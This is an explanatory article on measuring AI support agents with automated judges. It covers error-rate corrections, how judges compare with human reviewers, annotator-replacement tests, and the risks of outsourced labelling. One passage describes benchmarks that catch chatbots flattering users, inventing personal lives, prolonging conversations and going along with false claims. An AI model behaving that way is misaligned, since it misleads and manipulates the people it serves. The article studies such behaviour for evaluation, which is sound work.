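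The correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and a change to the agent can easily alter them. Suppose a new version of the agent fails on 13% of conversations instead of 10%, but its replies are smoother, so the judge catches only half of the failures. The judge would flag 10.9% of conversations, the old correction would turn this into 8.4%, and the company would wrongly think that the agent had improved.

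*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions, and other models judged the answers. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing. Using one correction for both models could then give a confident result in the wrong direction. In mathematics, the same judge's J was 0.52 on Qwen's answers and 0.40 on Gemma's, a difference that could be due to chance.

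Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them, and treating a clear difference as a reason not to share it. This check is useful but weak with 400 labels on the old agent and 400 on the new, because the margin on the change in J would be about 0.19. A fall from 0.70 to 0.55 could do considerable damage and still look like chance. Fiedler therefore treats a difference that could be zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction.

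An uncorrected judge can also rank agents in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues took Claude Sonnet's answers to a multiple-choice test and made a series of increasingly accurate versions by replacing wrong answers with right ones. When they scored these versions against GPT-4's answers instead of the correct ones, the ranking was badly wrong. GPT-4 had made many of the same mistakes as Claude, so correcting those shared mistakes lowered the score.

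Whether a company needs new labels depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Run the new judge on the existing labelled transcripts, unless someone used them to tune it |
| The number of failures, but not their kind | Use Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates until the next batch |
| The agent's model, prompt or tools | Label a random sample of the new agent's conversations |
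| The users or what they ask about | Label a new sample, with extra transcripts from any new kind of request |
| The rubric | Relabel the transcripts that the new rule affects |

Running the judge every month on a fixed set of old transcripts is a cheap way to detect changes in its behaviour, for instance because the provider has altered the model. This check can't reveal new kinds of failure by the agent, because the old transcripts don't contain them.

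Judges trained on human labels also need this attention. Janusko and colleagues point out that annotation guidelines, users' expectations and the chatbot itself can all change after training, and that a company may want to replace the underlying model. They suggest periodically retraining their small add-on, which would be cheaper than retraining a whole model. But each add-on is built for one model and one question, and they didn't test whether it would work on another model. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a problem of "shelf life" in their study of fine-tuned judges.

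For a company that can afford it, the simplest policy is to label a fresh random sample every month and use the weighted method. The company then doesn't have to assume that anything has stayed the same.

### When the human labels are wrong

All of these corrections move the judge's score towards the human labels, even when the labels are wrong. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to calibrate judges and acknowledges that its method inherits the limitations of the human preferences it learns from.

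Suppose staff would fail 10% of conversations. A clearer rubric has reduced the outside reviewers' false alarms to 2% of the conversations that staff would pass, but the reviewers still miss 40% of the failures, as they did in the audit. The formula for the share a judge flags applies to any imperfect rater. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* uses it for diagnostic tests, and here it gives the share that the reviewers fail:

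0.60 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 7.8%

Even a perfect correction of the judge would therefore give an estimate near 7.8%. More labels from the same reviewers would narrow the range around that figure without bringing it closer to the true 10%. With 400 labels, the margin from the labels alone is 2.6 points, so 10% is still within range. With 4,000 labels, which would cost $60,000, the range would be about 7.0% to 8.6% and would exclude the true rate.

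The judge would look worse than it is, too. If its mistakes were independent of the reviewers', its measured sensitivity would fall from 75% to 59%, mostly because the reviewers failed some good conversations that the judge rightly passed. If the judge and the reviewers tended to miss the same failures, such as the kettle refund, the judge could look better than it is. Tuning it to match the reviewers would then make it miss more of those failures.

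The in-house audit makes it possible to correct the reviewers in the same way that they corrected the judge. Staff labels take the place of the human labels, and the reviewers take the place of the judge. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives:

(0.078 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.058 ÷ 0.58 = 10%

Prediction-powered inference can also correct the failure rate estimated from reviewers' labels. If staff mark 2.2 percentage points more of the audited transcripts as failures than the reviewers do, the company adds 2.2 points to that rate.

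But the correction now depends on only 100 audited transcripts. Together with the 400 outside labels, they give a margin of about 5 points. Staff labels on the 100 transcripts alone would give 5.9, so the outside labels add little. For the same $8,000, staff could have labelled all 400 transcripts, and those labels combined with the judge's output would have given a margin of 2.2 points.

Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies to crowd workers as well as to language models, and it applies to the support company's reviewers too. The squared correlation between the reviewers' labels and the staff's is also about 0.42, so adding even an unlimited number of outside labels to the 100 staff labels would give only as much precision as about 170 staff labels. If the reviewers missed just 10% of failures and wrongly failed 1% of good conversations, that limit would rise to about 500 staff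 labels, and the margin of error with 400 outside labels would be under 4 points.

The corrected figure for a single month has a margin of 5 points, so on average it is about as far from the truth as the uncorrected 7.8%. It is still the better figure to report, because its errors go in both directions and shrink as the company audits more transcripts. Pooling five months of audits, at 100 transcripts a month, would reduce the uncertainty due to the reviewers' average error from 4.7 points to 2.1. Pooling is only valid if the reviewers made the same mistakes at the same rate throughout, so the company has to start again when it changes the rubric or the supplier changes the team.

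## Are trained reviewers still better judges than AI?

When the support company corrected its judge's score, it counted all 28 disagreements between the judge and the people as the judge's mistakes. The judge may have been right about some of them.

Whether people or models are better judges depends on the reviewers and the question. Models now usually match or beat single crowd workers, and they do about as well as trained annotators when answers can be checked against something definite. On some questions of judgement, people still agree with each other much more than any model agrees with them.

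### Crowd workers

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistants help people think and decide for themselves, for instance by giving a student hints instead of the solution. OpenAI's model o3 scored each response by deducting points for listed faults. To check o3's scores, the researchers had 468 workers from the crowd platform Prolific score 900 responses under nearly the same instructions, with about five workers on each.

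o3's scores had an alpha of 0.583 with the workers' average. A single worker's scores had an alpha of only 0.320 with the average of the other workers. The comparison slightly favours o3, because its target averaged one more person's score, but that is far too small an advantage to explain the gap.

A buyer who could afford only one opinion per response would therefore have come closer to the five workers' average by using o3. Because that average was the standard, the study can't show that o3 was better than the five workers together, or that the average was right. When the researchers read some of the disagreements, they tended to side with o3, but this was an informal check by the people who had designed the scoring.

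*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares crowd workers, PhD students and 13 models on the same instructions. The tasks came from 14 published political science studies and included judging whether a text discussed taxes or attacked an opponent. Three PhD students, who also wrote the paper, labelled 100 texts from each study. Each of the 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts from one study: the 10 on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. Recent models agreed with the students more closely than the crowd workers did, on both the easier and the harder tasks.

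### Trained annotators

The same study also compares the models with the students. On the seven tasks where the students agreed best, their alpha with each other averaged 0.61. The models' alphas with the students ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest model. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha with each other was only 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

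The students had no training round and did not discuss hard cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked. The researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more closely. A clearer written rubric can provide some of the benefit of training, though. On one of the harder tasks, the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and the students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models then reached 0.54 or more, but two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

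Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), at the chip company Nvidia, set a harder test in *Judge's Verdict*. Their annotators had degrees and previous experience of similar work. They studied worked examples, completed a 350-task pilot with a pass mark of 80%, and attended weekly review sessions. Three of them scored each of 1,994 AI-written answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to how well it matched a reference answer. Then 54 models did the same job.

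Pairs of human annotators had an average kappa of 0.801. The paper classes 23 of the models as "human-like" and another four as "super-consistent" because they agreed with people unusually well. The best model's kappa was 0.813, so the differences at the top are tiny. Some of the "human-like" models had kappas below 0.77, so the label includes models that were slightly worse than a second person. The researchers based the normal human range on only three pairs of annotators.

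Newer models were not always better judges. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had the highest correlation with the annotators' average score (0.880), compared with 0.809 for GPT-5's chat version. A company that upgrades its judge can't assume agreement will improve.

The annotators and models in this study could all see the reference answer, which makes judging easier. A judge of support conversations has a similar advantage if it can see the payment system's reply, but not if it has to decide whether an apology was adequate. The design also hides mistakes by the experts who wrote the reference answers. If a reference answer were wrong, the annotators and models would all mark a correct answer as wrong, and their agreement would look excellent. When several good systems give the same answer and it is marked wrong, someone should check the reference against the original document.

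### Questions of judgement

*Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage emotional dependence, for instance by flattering users or presenting themselves as human. Six annotators, working in pairs, judged whether 90 chatbot responses broke a given rule. The two annotators in each pair agreed on 88.9% of responses, and the automated judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time. By this measure, the judge was nearly as good as another annotator.

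In a second study, the same researchers took 20 new responses for each of nine rules and compared three judges with the annotators. The table shows six of the rules.

| What the chatbot must not do | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and people | Gemini 3.1 Pro and people | GPT-5.4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a personal life | 95% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Claim to have emotions | 85% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
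| Imitate human speech habits | 75% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Try to prolong the conversation | 95% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| Go along with wrong claims | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Flatter the user | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| All nine rules | 86.7% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 71.7% |

Each figure is rough because there are so few responses per rule. But all three judges fell at least 20 points short of people on flattery, so the problem probably isn't limited to one model. To apply the flattery rule, a reader has to decide whether the praise is more than the user's message deserves, whereas anyone can see an invented childhood in the text.

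Claude Opus 4.6 had an advantage because the researchers had rewritten the rubrics until its verdicts matched their own reading of the rules. Using the same rubrics across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.4 marked 79% of the responses it checked for prolonging the conversation as violations, compared with 49% for Claude. Yet the three judges ranked the chatbots in almost the same order overall (the rank correlations were all at least 0.96). A company could therefore use any of them to compare two agents, but it would report very different failure rates depending on which it chose.

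### Similar agreement, different mistakes

Two raters can agree with people equally often overall and still make quite different mistakes. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a study of how AI models respond when users disagree with them, an automated judge matched an expert on 82.2% of labels, while the two experts matched each other on 77.5%. By this measure, the judge looks slightly better than a second expert.

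One of the labels recorded whether the model kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. The judge and the expert matched on 70.9% of these labels, and the two experts matched on 69.0%. But on the 69 responses where both experts chose the same label, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. This figure rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the four options to keeping or giving up the claim, so the judge could usually tell whether a model had given way but often misjudged how far.

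A company can make the same check with labels it already has. The transcripts on which all its reviewers agree are mostly the clear ones, so a judge that often disagrees with the reviewers on those transcripts is probably making real mistakes.

Agreement between several automated judges is weaker evidence than it looks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had scientists and three AI models assess individual points from reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. On whether a point was significant, two scientists agreed with an AC1 of 0.44, and a model and a scientist with an AC1 of between 0.43 and 0.55, so any of the models could apparently have stood in for a second scientist. Two models agreed with each other much more often, with an AC1 of between 0.83 and 0.88. The models seem to share a standard that the scientists don't, and the paper has no direct evidence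 about which standard is closer to the truth. A majority vote among three such models therefore adds little to the judgement of one.

People also still know things that models don't. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people with two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, on eight sets of questions. In every set, people got some questions right that both models missed.

It is harder to know in advance which questions to give to people, because they don't always do better than the model on questions where it is unsure. The researchers looked at questions where no more than three of Sonnet's five attempts gave the same answer, and counted the cases where only one side was right. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. On a set of safety questions, Sonnet was right 17 times and people 11. Before making it a policy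 to send an AI judge's uncertain cases to reviewers, it is worth testing the approach on a few dozen transcripts.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these comparisons gives a rule for when a judge is good enough to replace a reviewer. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one. Their test asks whether using the model is at least as sensible as hiring one more reviewer of the same kind. It needs at least three people to label the same random items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. For three reviewers called A, B and C, it works like this:

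1. Set reviewer A's labels aside.
2. For each transcript, compare A's label and the model's label with those of B and C. Whichever matches them better wins, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Subtract the model's share of wins from A's share.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the difference is reliably smaller than an allowance chosen in advance.
5. Do the same for B and C, with a stricter significance threshold because three tests give chance more opportunities.
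6. Accept the model if it succeeds against at least half of the reviewers.

The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the reviewers are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

When three reviewers give pass-or-fail labels, A and the model tie on most transcripts. The exceptions are those where B and C agree with each other but A and the model disagree. Suppose that, among 100 transcripts, the model stands alone against all three reviewers on six, and A stands alone against the other two and the model on three. A then wins or ties on 97% of transcripts and the model on 94%. The gap is 3 points, with a standard error of 3 points. This is well within an allowance of 15 points, so the model succeeds against A.

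The test is too easy when failures are rare. Suppose reviewers A, B and C all fail the same seven transcripts, and each also fails three that nobody else does. A "judge" that passes everything without reading it would lose to A on the seven and win on A's three. The gap is only 4 points, so it would succeed against A, and likewise against B and C. With an allowance of 0.1, it would narrowly fail the test.

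Calderon and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own data. In a set of machine-written summaries, 89% had the top mark for factual consistency, and a model that always gave the top mark would have passed the test. They correct for this by weighting the items so that rare labels count as much in total as common ones. The same model would then clearly fail. A support company should use the weighted version, since an allowance of 15 points is larger than its agent's whole failure rate.

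The original experiments used six models from 2024 and ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results varied between questions about the same material. All the models that assessed photographs of skin lesions passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A company should therefore test each item in its rubric separately.

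### A version for larger teams

The original test requires the same people to label every item, but a supplier with a large team seldom works that way. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It takes three human labels for each item, swaps one of them for the model's, and compares alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples. The model passes if any increase in disagreement is reliably below 10%.

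The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each. Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four of the datasets. In one of those four, agreement between people had an alpha of 0.90, and swapping in labels from the best model lowered it to 0.61.

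A model can also pass overall and still differ from some of the people it would replace. In one dataset, people from different backgrounds judged how safe an AI's conversations were. Four models passed when Omar and colleagues treated the annotators as one group. When they tested 13 age, education, gender and race groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed with Latinx annotators. A company with varied customers would want to know about such differences for a question such as whether a reply sounded rude.

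About 100 items were often enough here too, though pass-or-fail labels need more. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if agreement between people, measured by alpha, is at least 0.2. When alpha is below about 0.1, even random labels can pass, because replacing one near-random label with another changes little.

Neither version uses the company's own judgement. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for a single trusted expert, which compares how often the AI judge and each hired reviewer match the expert's labels. After its audit, the company has the data this variant requires, since each of the 100 transcripts has a staff label, three outside labels and the AI judge's verdict. The result would show whether next month's labels could come from the AI judge instead of the supplier.

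### Showing that a judge is better than people

All these methods measure agreement with people, so they can't show that a judge is better than people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as pass or fail, a model that repeats the reviewers' majority vote gets the highest possible score on their measure. Catching an error that every reviewer missed can therefore only lower a model's score. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with people.

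Agreement is still informative when people's errors are mostly random. Omar and colleagues checked this on a set of small photographs with known correct labels. The average person labelled 94% of them correctly. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people's mistakes about blurry photographs are probably more random than reviewers' mistakes about a well-worded reply to a failed refund.

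One way to address the objection is to settle the disagreements with independent evidence, as in the audit. Staff could check the payment and delivery records for the 28 disputed support transcripts at 12 minutes per transcript, for a total of $560.

Suppose the records support the judge in 12 cases and the human labels in 16. Eight of the 18 transcripts that only the judge failed are then real failures, and four of the ten that only people failed are fine.

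| | If the human labels are right | After checking the records |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 400 | 40 | 44 |
| Failures the judge caught | 30 (75%) | 38 (86%) |
| Judge's false alarms | 18 | 10 |
| Failures people caught | 40 (100%) | 36 (82%) |
| People's false alarms | 0 | 4 |

The AI judge now seems better at finding failures than the reviewers meant to check it, though it still raises more false alarms. The reviewers made fewer mistakes overall. They were right in 16 of the 28 cases where only one side was right, but that lead could easily be chance. One side would have to be right in at least 20 of those cases for the company to be reasonably sure which is more accurate.

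Checking the disagreements is enough to compare the two, because any mistake they share counts equally against both. To find out how good either one is, the company also has to check some of the 372 transcripts on which they agreed. If staff checked a random 50 of these and found one failure that both had missed, that would imply about seven such failures in the whole group. The estimated number of failures would rise from 44 to 51, and the share the judge caught would fall back to about 75%.

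Another way is to check predictions against actual results. Luo and colleagues (2024), whose results Calderon and colleagues cite, had language models and human experts predict the outcomes of neuroscience experiments. On average, the models were right 81.4% of the time and the experts 63.4%. The models could score higher than the experts because the predictions were scored against the result of each experiment.

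*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) shows how poorly experts can judge which research ideas will work. Language researchers predicted which idea had worked better in each of 45 pairs from their own specialities. The study picked the best of five researchers for each topic by their scores on these same pairs, which favoured the experts. Those chosen were still right only 60% of the time, which could be chance with so few pairs. If a company had used their answers as its reference, a model that was always right would have appeared wrong on 40% of pairs.

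Comparing a model with the human average can also make the model look better than it is. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam on which three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but loses to two of the three people. When the correct answers are known, Calderon and colleagues suggest setting the allowance to zero and counting how many of the people the model beats.

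For the support agent, useful outcomes include whether the refund reached the customer and whether the customer wrote again about the same problem within two weeks. It would be some evidence for the judge if customers wrote again more often after conversations that only the judge failed than after those that only the reviewers failed. This evidence is noisy because some customers give up without complaining and others write again although nothing went wrong. With fewer than 30 disputed transcripts a month, the company would need several months of outcomes before it could rely on the difference.

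## What goes wrong when labelling is contracted out?

Comparing an automated judge with human labels only makes sense if people gave the labels. A buyer who outsources the work usually can't see who is labelling, how much time they have or who else sees the transcripts. The supplier controls all of this, and some suppliers have had serious trouble with it.

### Reviewers who secretly use AI

A reviewer can paste a transcript and the rubric into a chatbot and copy its answer. That might take one minute instead of twelve, so a reviewer paid per transcript could earn many times as much per hour.

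In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, an early attempt to measure this, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they gave a summarising task had used a language model. They reused the task from a previous study and based their estimate on keystroke records and a classifier that picked out AI-written text. They warned that the figure might not apply to tasks that suit language models less well. Choosing pass or fail involves much less writing than a summary does, but reading a long transcript is tedious enough to tempt reviewers to use a language model.

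A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated language model use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI, and making it harder by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. The AI-written summaries were good but resembled one another. That resemblance is a problem for a company testing a judge, because reviewers who consult the same model will agree with each other and look reliable.

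More recent evidence shows that expert work has the same problem, but doesn't show how common it is. Much of it comes from Josh Dzieza's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, a March 2026 investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, reposted in full as *你可能會是下個目標*. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers, including Katya, the content marketer who rated chatbot conversations for Mercor. Data companies strictly forbid workers to use AI, and the companies' employees described constantly struggling to screen it out. One retail expert had to write requests that a model would fail. When her target time per task dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if it did, make it sound more human.

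Scale AI has faced the same problem. Its supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's writing, according to *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore's Futurism article about an Inc. magazine investigation. The retail expert's last step shows how easily a worker can try to get around such tools.

In the support example, suppose each transcript has one reviewer, and some reviewers copy their verdicts from the model the company uses as its judge, while the others label all their transcripts correctly.

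| Share of labels copied | Failure rate from the labels | Judge's apparent sensitivity | Judge's agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 75% | 93% |
| A third | 10.7% | 84% | 95% |
| Two-thirds | 11.3% | 93% | 98% |
| All | 12% | 100% | 100% |

The more labels the reviewers copy, the better the judge looks. The failure rate follows a simple formula:

Failure rate from the labels = true rate + share copied × (judge's rate − true rate)

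If reviewers copy every label, the company has paid $2,000 to confirm its own 12% rate. The rate moves by only two points, but copying does more harm if the company wants to find the failures its judge misses. If reviewers copied a third of the labels, they would find only about seven of those ten failures.

Having three reviewers label each transcript only partly protects against reviewers who copy a model's verdict. If each reading has a one-in-three chance of being copied, at least two of the three will be copies on 26% of transcripts, and the model's verdict will win the vote. It also doesn't help much if the reviewers use a different model from the judge, since models tend to make similar mistakes.

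Copied labels are harder to detect than copied summaries, because a pass or fail contains no text to analyse. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes measuring how far workers' answers agree after accounting for an AI's labels on the same items. A support company could apply the idea to the 352 transcripts its judge passed. If two reviewers independently fail several of the same ones, they have probably noticed something the judge missed, because reviewers who copied their labels from the judge's model would have passed nearly all of them.

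The company can repeat the check with other popular models. Checking 400 transcripts costs about $13 per model. An honest reviewer in the example would disagree with the judge on about 14 transcripts out of 200, so a reviewer who never disagreed would stand out. That wouldn't prove copying, because a careful reviewer will often agree with a good model. A stronger test is to include gold items that several models get wrong and for which the payment log shows the correct label. A reviewer who keeps making the models' mistakes on these items is either copying or not reading the tool results.

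The rule on reviewers' use of AI should distinguish between translating an unfamiliar phrase and choosing the label. If reviewers routinely ignore a blanket ban, they have a reason to hide both uses. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from crowd workers about when workers' use of AI was acceptable. It also asked whether the researchers had used generative AI to fill in the survey. A buyer can likewise ask reviewers whether they used AI, but they are unlikely to answer honestly if they will lose their pay for saying yes.

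### Time pressure

Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, demands rose while the time allowed and the pay fell. Software called Insightful tracked work to the second. Mercor could deduct time the software classed as unproductive, and workers who stopped typing for a few minutes got a message asking whether they had been working. This is a poor way to monitor reviewers, who may need to read a long support conversation for ten minutes before they have anything to type.

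Chris, who had lost a job drafting television episodes, began switching Insightful off while he read instructions. If he went over the target time, he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid. He had seen colleagues mention on Slack that they had exceeded the target, and they were gone by the next day.

Unpaid work like this also makes the supplier's time records wrong. A buyer who checks the time spent on each transcript to catch people who rush may see 12 minutes where the reviewer took 20. The buyer will think the target is realistic and keep it. Many recorded times just under the limit are a reason to suspect under-reporting.

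Some of the pressure on reviewers comes from the buyer. People in the industry described to Dzieza how an AI developer changes its instructions partway through a project. Each task then takes longer, so the supplier's original quote is too low, and the supplier cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. A support company could easily cause the same problem by adding rules to its rubric after an audit. If the new rules raise the time per reading from 12 minutes to 15, the 1,200 readings cost $7,500 instead of $6,000. Under a fixed price, either the supplier absorbs the extra $1,500 or the reviewers have to hurry. The company can remove that reason to hurry by timing a small batch after each change to the rubric and paying for the extra time.

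### Poor training and turnover

Of the jobs in Dzieza's article, Katya's work rating real users' conversations is the most similar to checking a support agent. She got the offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes later, and worked until she couldn't stay awake. Another worker described asking managers for guidance and getting a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the words "Use your judgment."

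On a Mercor project tagging Instagram videos for Meta, thousands of people lost their places and were then offered the same job for less pay. The new project no longer had help and support channels, and workers could no longer message one another. At OpenAI, a shared chat room and office hours were part of the effort that brought labellers close to the researchers' standard. Without such channels, reviewers who find a gap in the rubric have to guess, and each may guess differently.

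Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change. She attributed many of the complaints to people expecting a full-time job. That is a fair answer to complaints about irregular work, but it doesn't address whether people had enough time or guidance to do the work well. The companies say they need the monitoring software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

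The problems extend beyond Mercor. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers employed by 28 suppliers. It found that 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated time felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. The researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so those with complaints may have been more likely to answer, and the percentages may be too high for the industry as a whole. They are still high enough that a buyer should ask about training.

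The median worker in the survey had been with their current employer for one year. Some leave without warning. On the platform run by Surge, workers learn they have lost the job when they log in and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death". A reviewer who leaves takes their knowledge of the buyer's policy with them, and one who never finds out what they did wrong can't correct it. Replacing two of the six reviewers in the example would cost only $200 in training time. But the company could no longer assume that the audits of the old team applied to the new one, so the contract should require the supplier to report changes in the team.

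### Has anyone measured the effect on labels?

AWU-CWA and TechEquity infer from workers' accounts that workers' lack of control leads to riskier AI systems. Workers are well placed to know when they haven't had time to read something, but neither the survey nor Dzieza's interviews compared labels made under pressure with labels made without it. A rushed reviewer might make many more mistakes, or might mostly cut time that didn't affect the result.

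A company could test this by randomly assigning half its transcripts a 12-minute target and the other half an eight-minute one, then comparing both sets of labels with its own staff's. If the shorter target lowered agreement with staff from 88% to 80%, staff would have to audit about 325 transcripts in each half, at a total cost of $13,000, to have a good chance of detecting the drop. A company that already audits 100 transcripts a month could spread the test over seven months for little extra money. In the meantime, it could add a box to the form for "not enough time to read this properly", though reviewers will use it only if the supplier doesn't penalise them for it.

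### Fake and borrowed accounts

A screening test is useful only if the person who passes it also does the work. Someone who fails can buy an account from someone who passed. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake AI-training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the journalists alerted it, but sellers were also active on WhatsApp and Telegram. The main labelling companies ban the resale of accounts and say they have safeguards against it.

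Scale AI is the best-documented case of a supplier losing control of its workforce. Inc. obtained internal documents about a project to train Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. The project was meant to use experts in the relevant fields, but according to Landymore, contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and text written by GPT. Many were paid anyway, and some whom Scale removed used a VPN to return. A former manager told Inc. that clients had asked for people with certain degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them. The manager also said that Scale had on one occasion assigned 800 spammers to the team at once.

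Scale's spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had ways to find spam and remove it before delivering work to clients. Both accounts could be partly true, since the documents describe what people submitted and the spokesperson was talking about what Scale delivered. The former manager claimed there weren't enough people to track down the spammers, which makes it hard to believe that Scale caught all the spam. But Landymore's account doesn't show how much of it reached Google.

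Duplicate accounts are a less obvious risk. If three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But if one person secretly runs two of the accounts and gives the same label from both, that person decides every vote and accuracy drops back to 80%. The company also pays for an opinion it doesn't get, and agreement between the accounts goes up. Two accounts that almost never differ, even on hard transcripts, are therefore worth investigating.

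Scale also barred people in some countries from certain projects. That shuts out honest workers there, but dishonest ones can get around the ban with a VPN. A buyer who needs qualified reviewers would do better to choose a few at random, ask the supplier for proof of their qualifications, and speak to them by video. The supplier should also repeat its identity checks during the project and investigate any account whose accuracy or working hours suddenly change.

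### Monitoring and privacy

The measures that catch borrowed accounts and copied labels can also invade reviewers' privacy. On 27 October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about Outlier, Scale's platform for freelance workers. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb objects to extensive tracking and compulsory biometric checks, which it argues break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

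*Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the complaints, which describe up to 19 trackers that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video replay of a whole work session. Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

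The monitoring matters to the buyer even if it turns out to be lawful. If a replay shows what was on the reviewer's screen, it may contain the customer's conversation, and the supplier or the maker of the monitoring software may keep the recording after the buyer thinks the transcript has been deleted. The contract should therefore cover recordings of the work as well as the transcripts.

The customers in the transcripts have even less say. Katya, for example, was a freelancer reading what seemed to be real users' chats. Removing names and card numbers helps, but a customer may mention an illness, a divorce or an unusual job that identifies them anyway. Under the GDPR, a company needs a written contract with any supplier that labels personal data for it, and the supplier needs the company's permission to pass the data to another firm. The company should also check that its privacy notice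 tells customers about this kind of review.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, attackers breached Mercor by putting malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that many programs use to connect to language models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor. The breach led to a class-action lawsuit affecting more than 40,000 people. The Next Web cites reporting by Wired that the attackers may also have obtained details of how leading AI models are trained.

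According to a press report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a Meta spokesman confirmed the pause. The report also covers lawsuits alleging that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, claims that Mercor strongly disputes. OpenAI kept its Mercor projects running while it investigated. It said the breach had not affected its users' data, but it was still checking whether its own datasets were exposed, according to Benzinga.

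A support company has fewer secrets than an AI laboratory, but an attacker could still use its transcripts and rubric together to learn how the agent decides on refunds and which false claims it tends to accept. Mercor's customers couldn't have prevented the attack, because the weak point was in software that Mercor used.

A buyer can limit how many transcripts could be stolen from a supplier. If the buyer sends about 400 a month, a supplier that deletes each monthly batch once the buyer accepts it will hold about 400 at a time, while one that keeps everything for a year will hold 4,800. It is safer still to have reviewers read the transcripts in the buyer's own system, with no option to download them in bulk. The contract should also set a deadline for reporting a breach and let the buyer stop sending work while it investigates.

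### Suppliers with other loyalties

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Soon afterwards, according to Landymore, Google, one of Scale's largest customers and a competitor of Meta, stopped working with Scale. noyb still listed Google among Scale's customers in October 2026, so the split may not have been complete or permanent, or the list may have been out of date.

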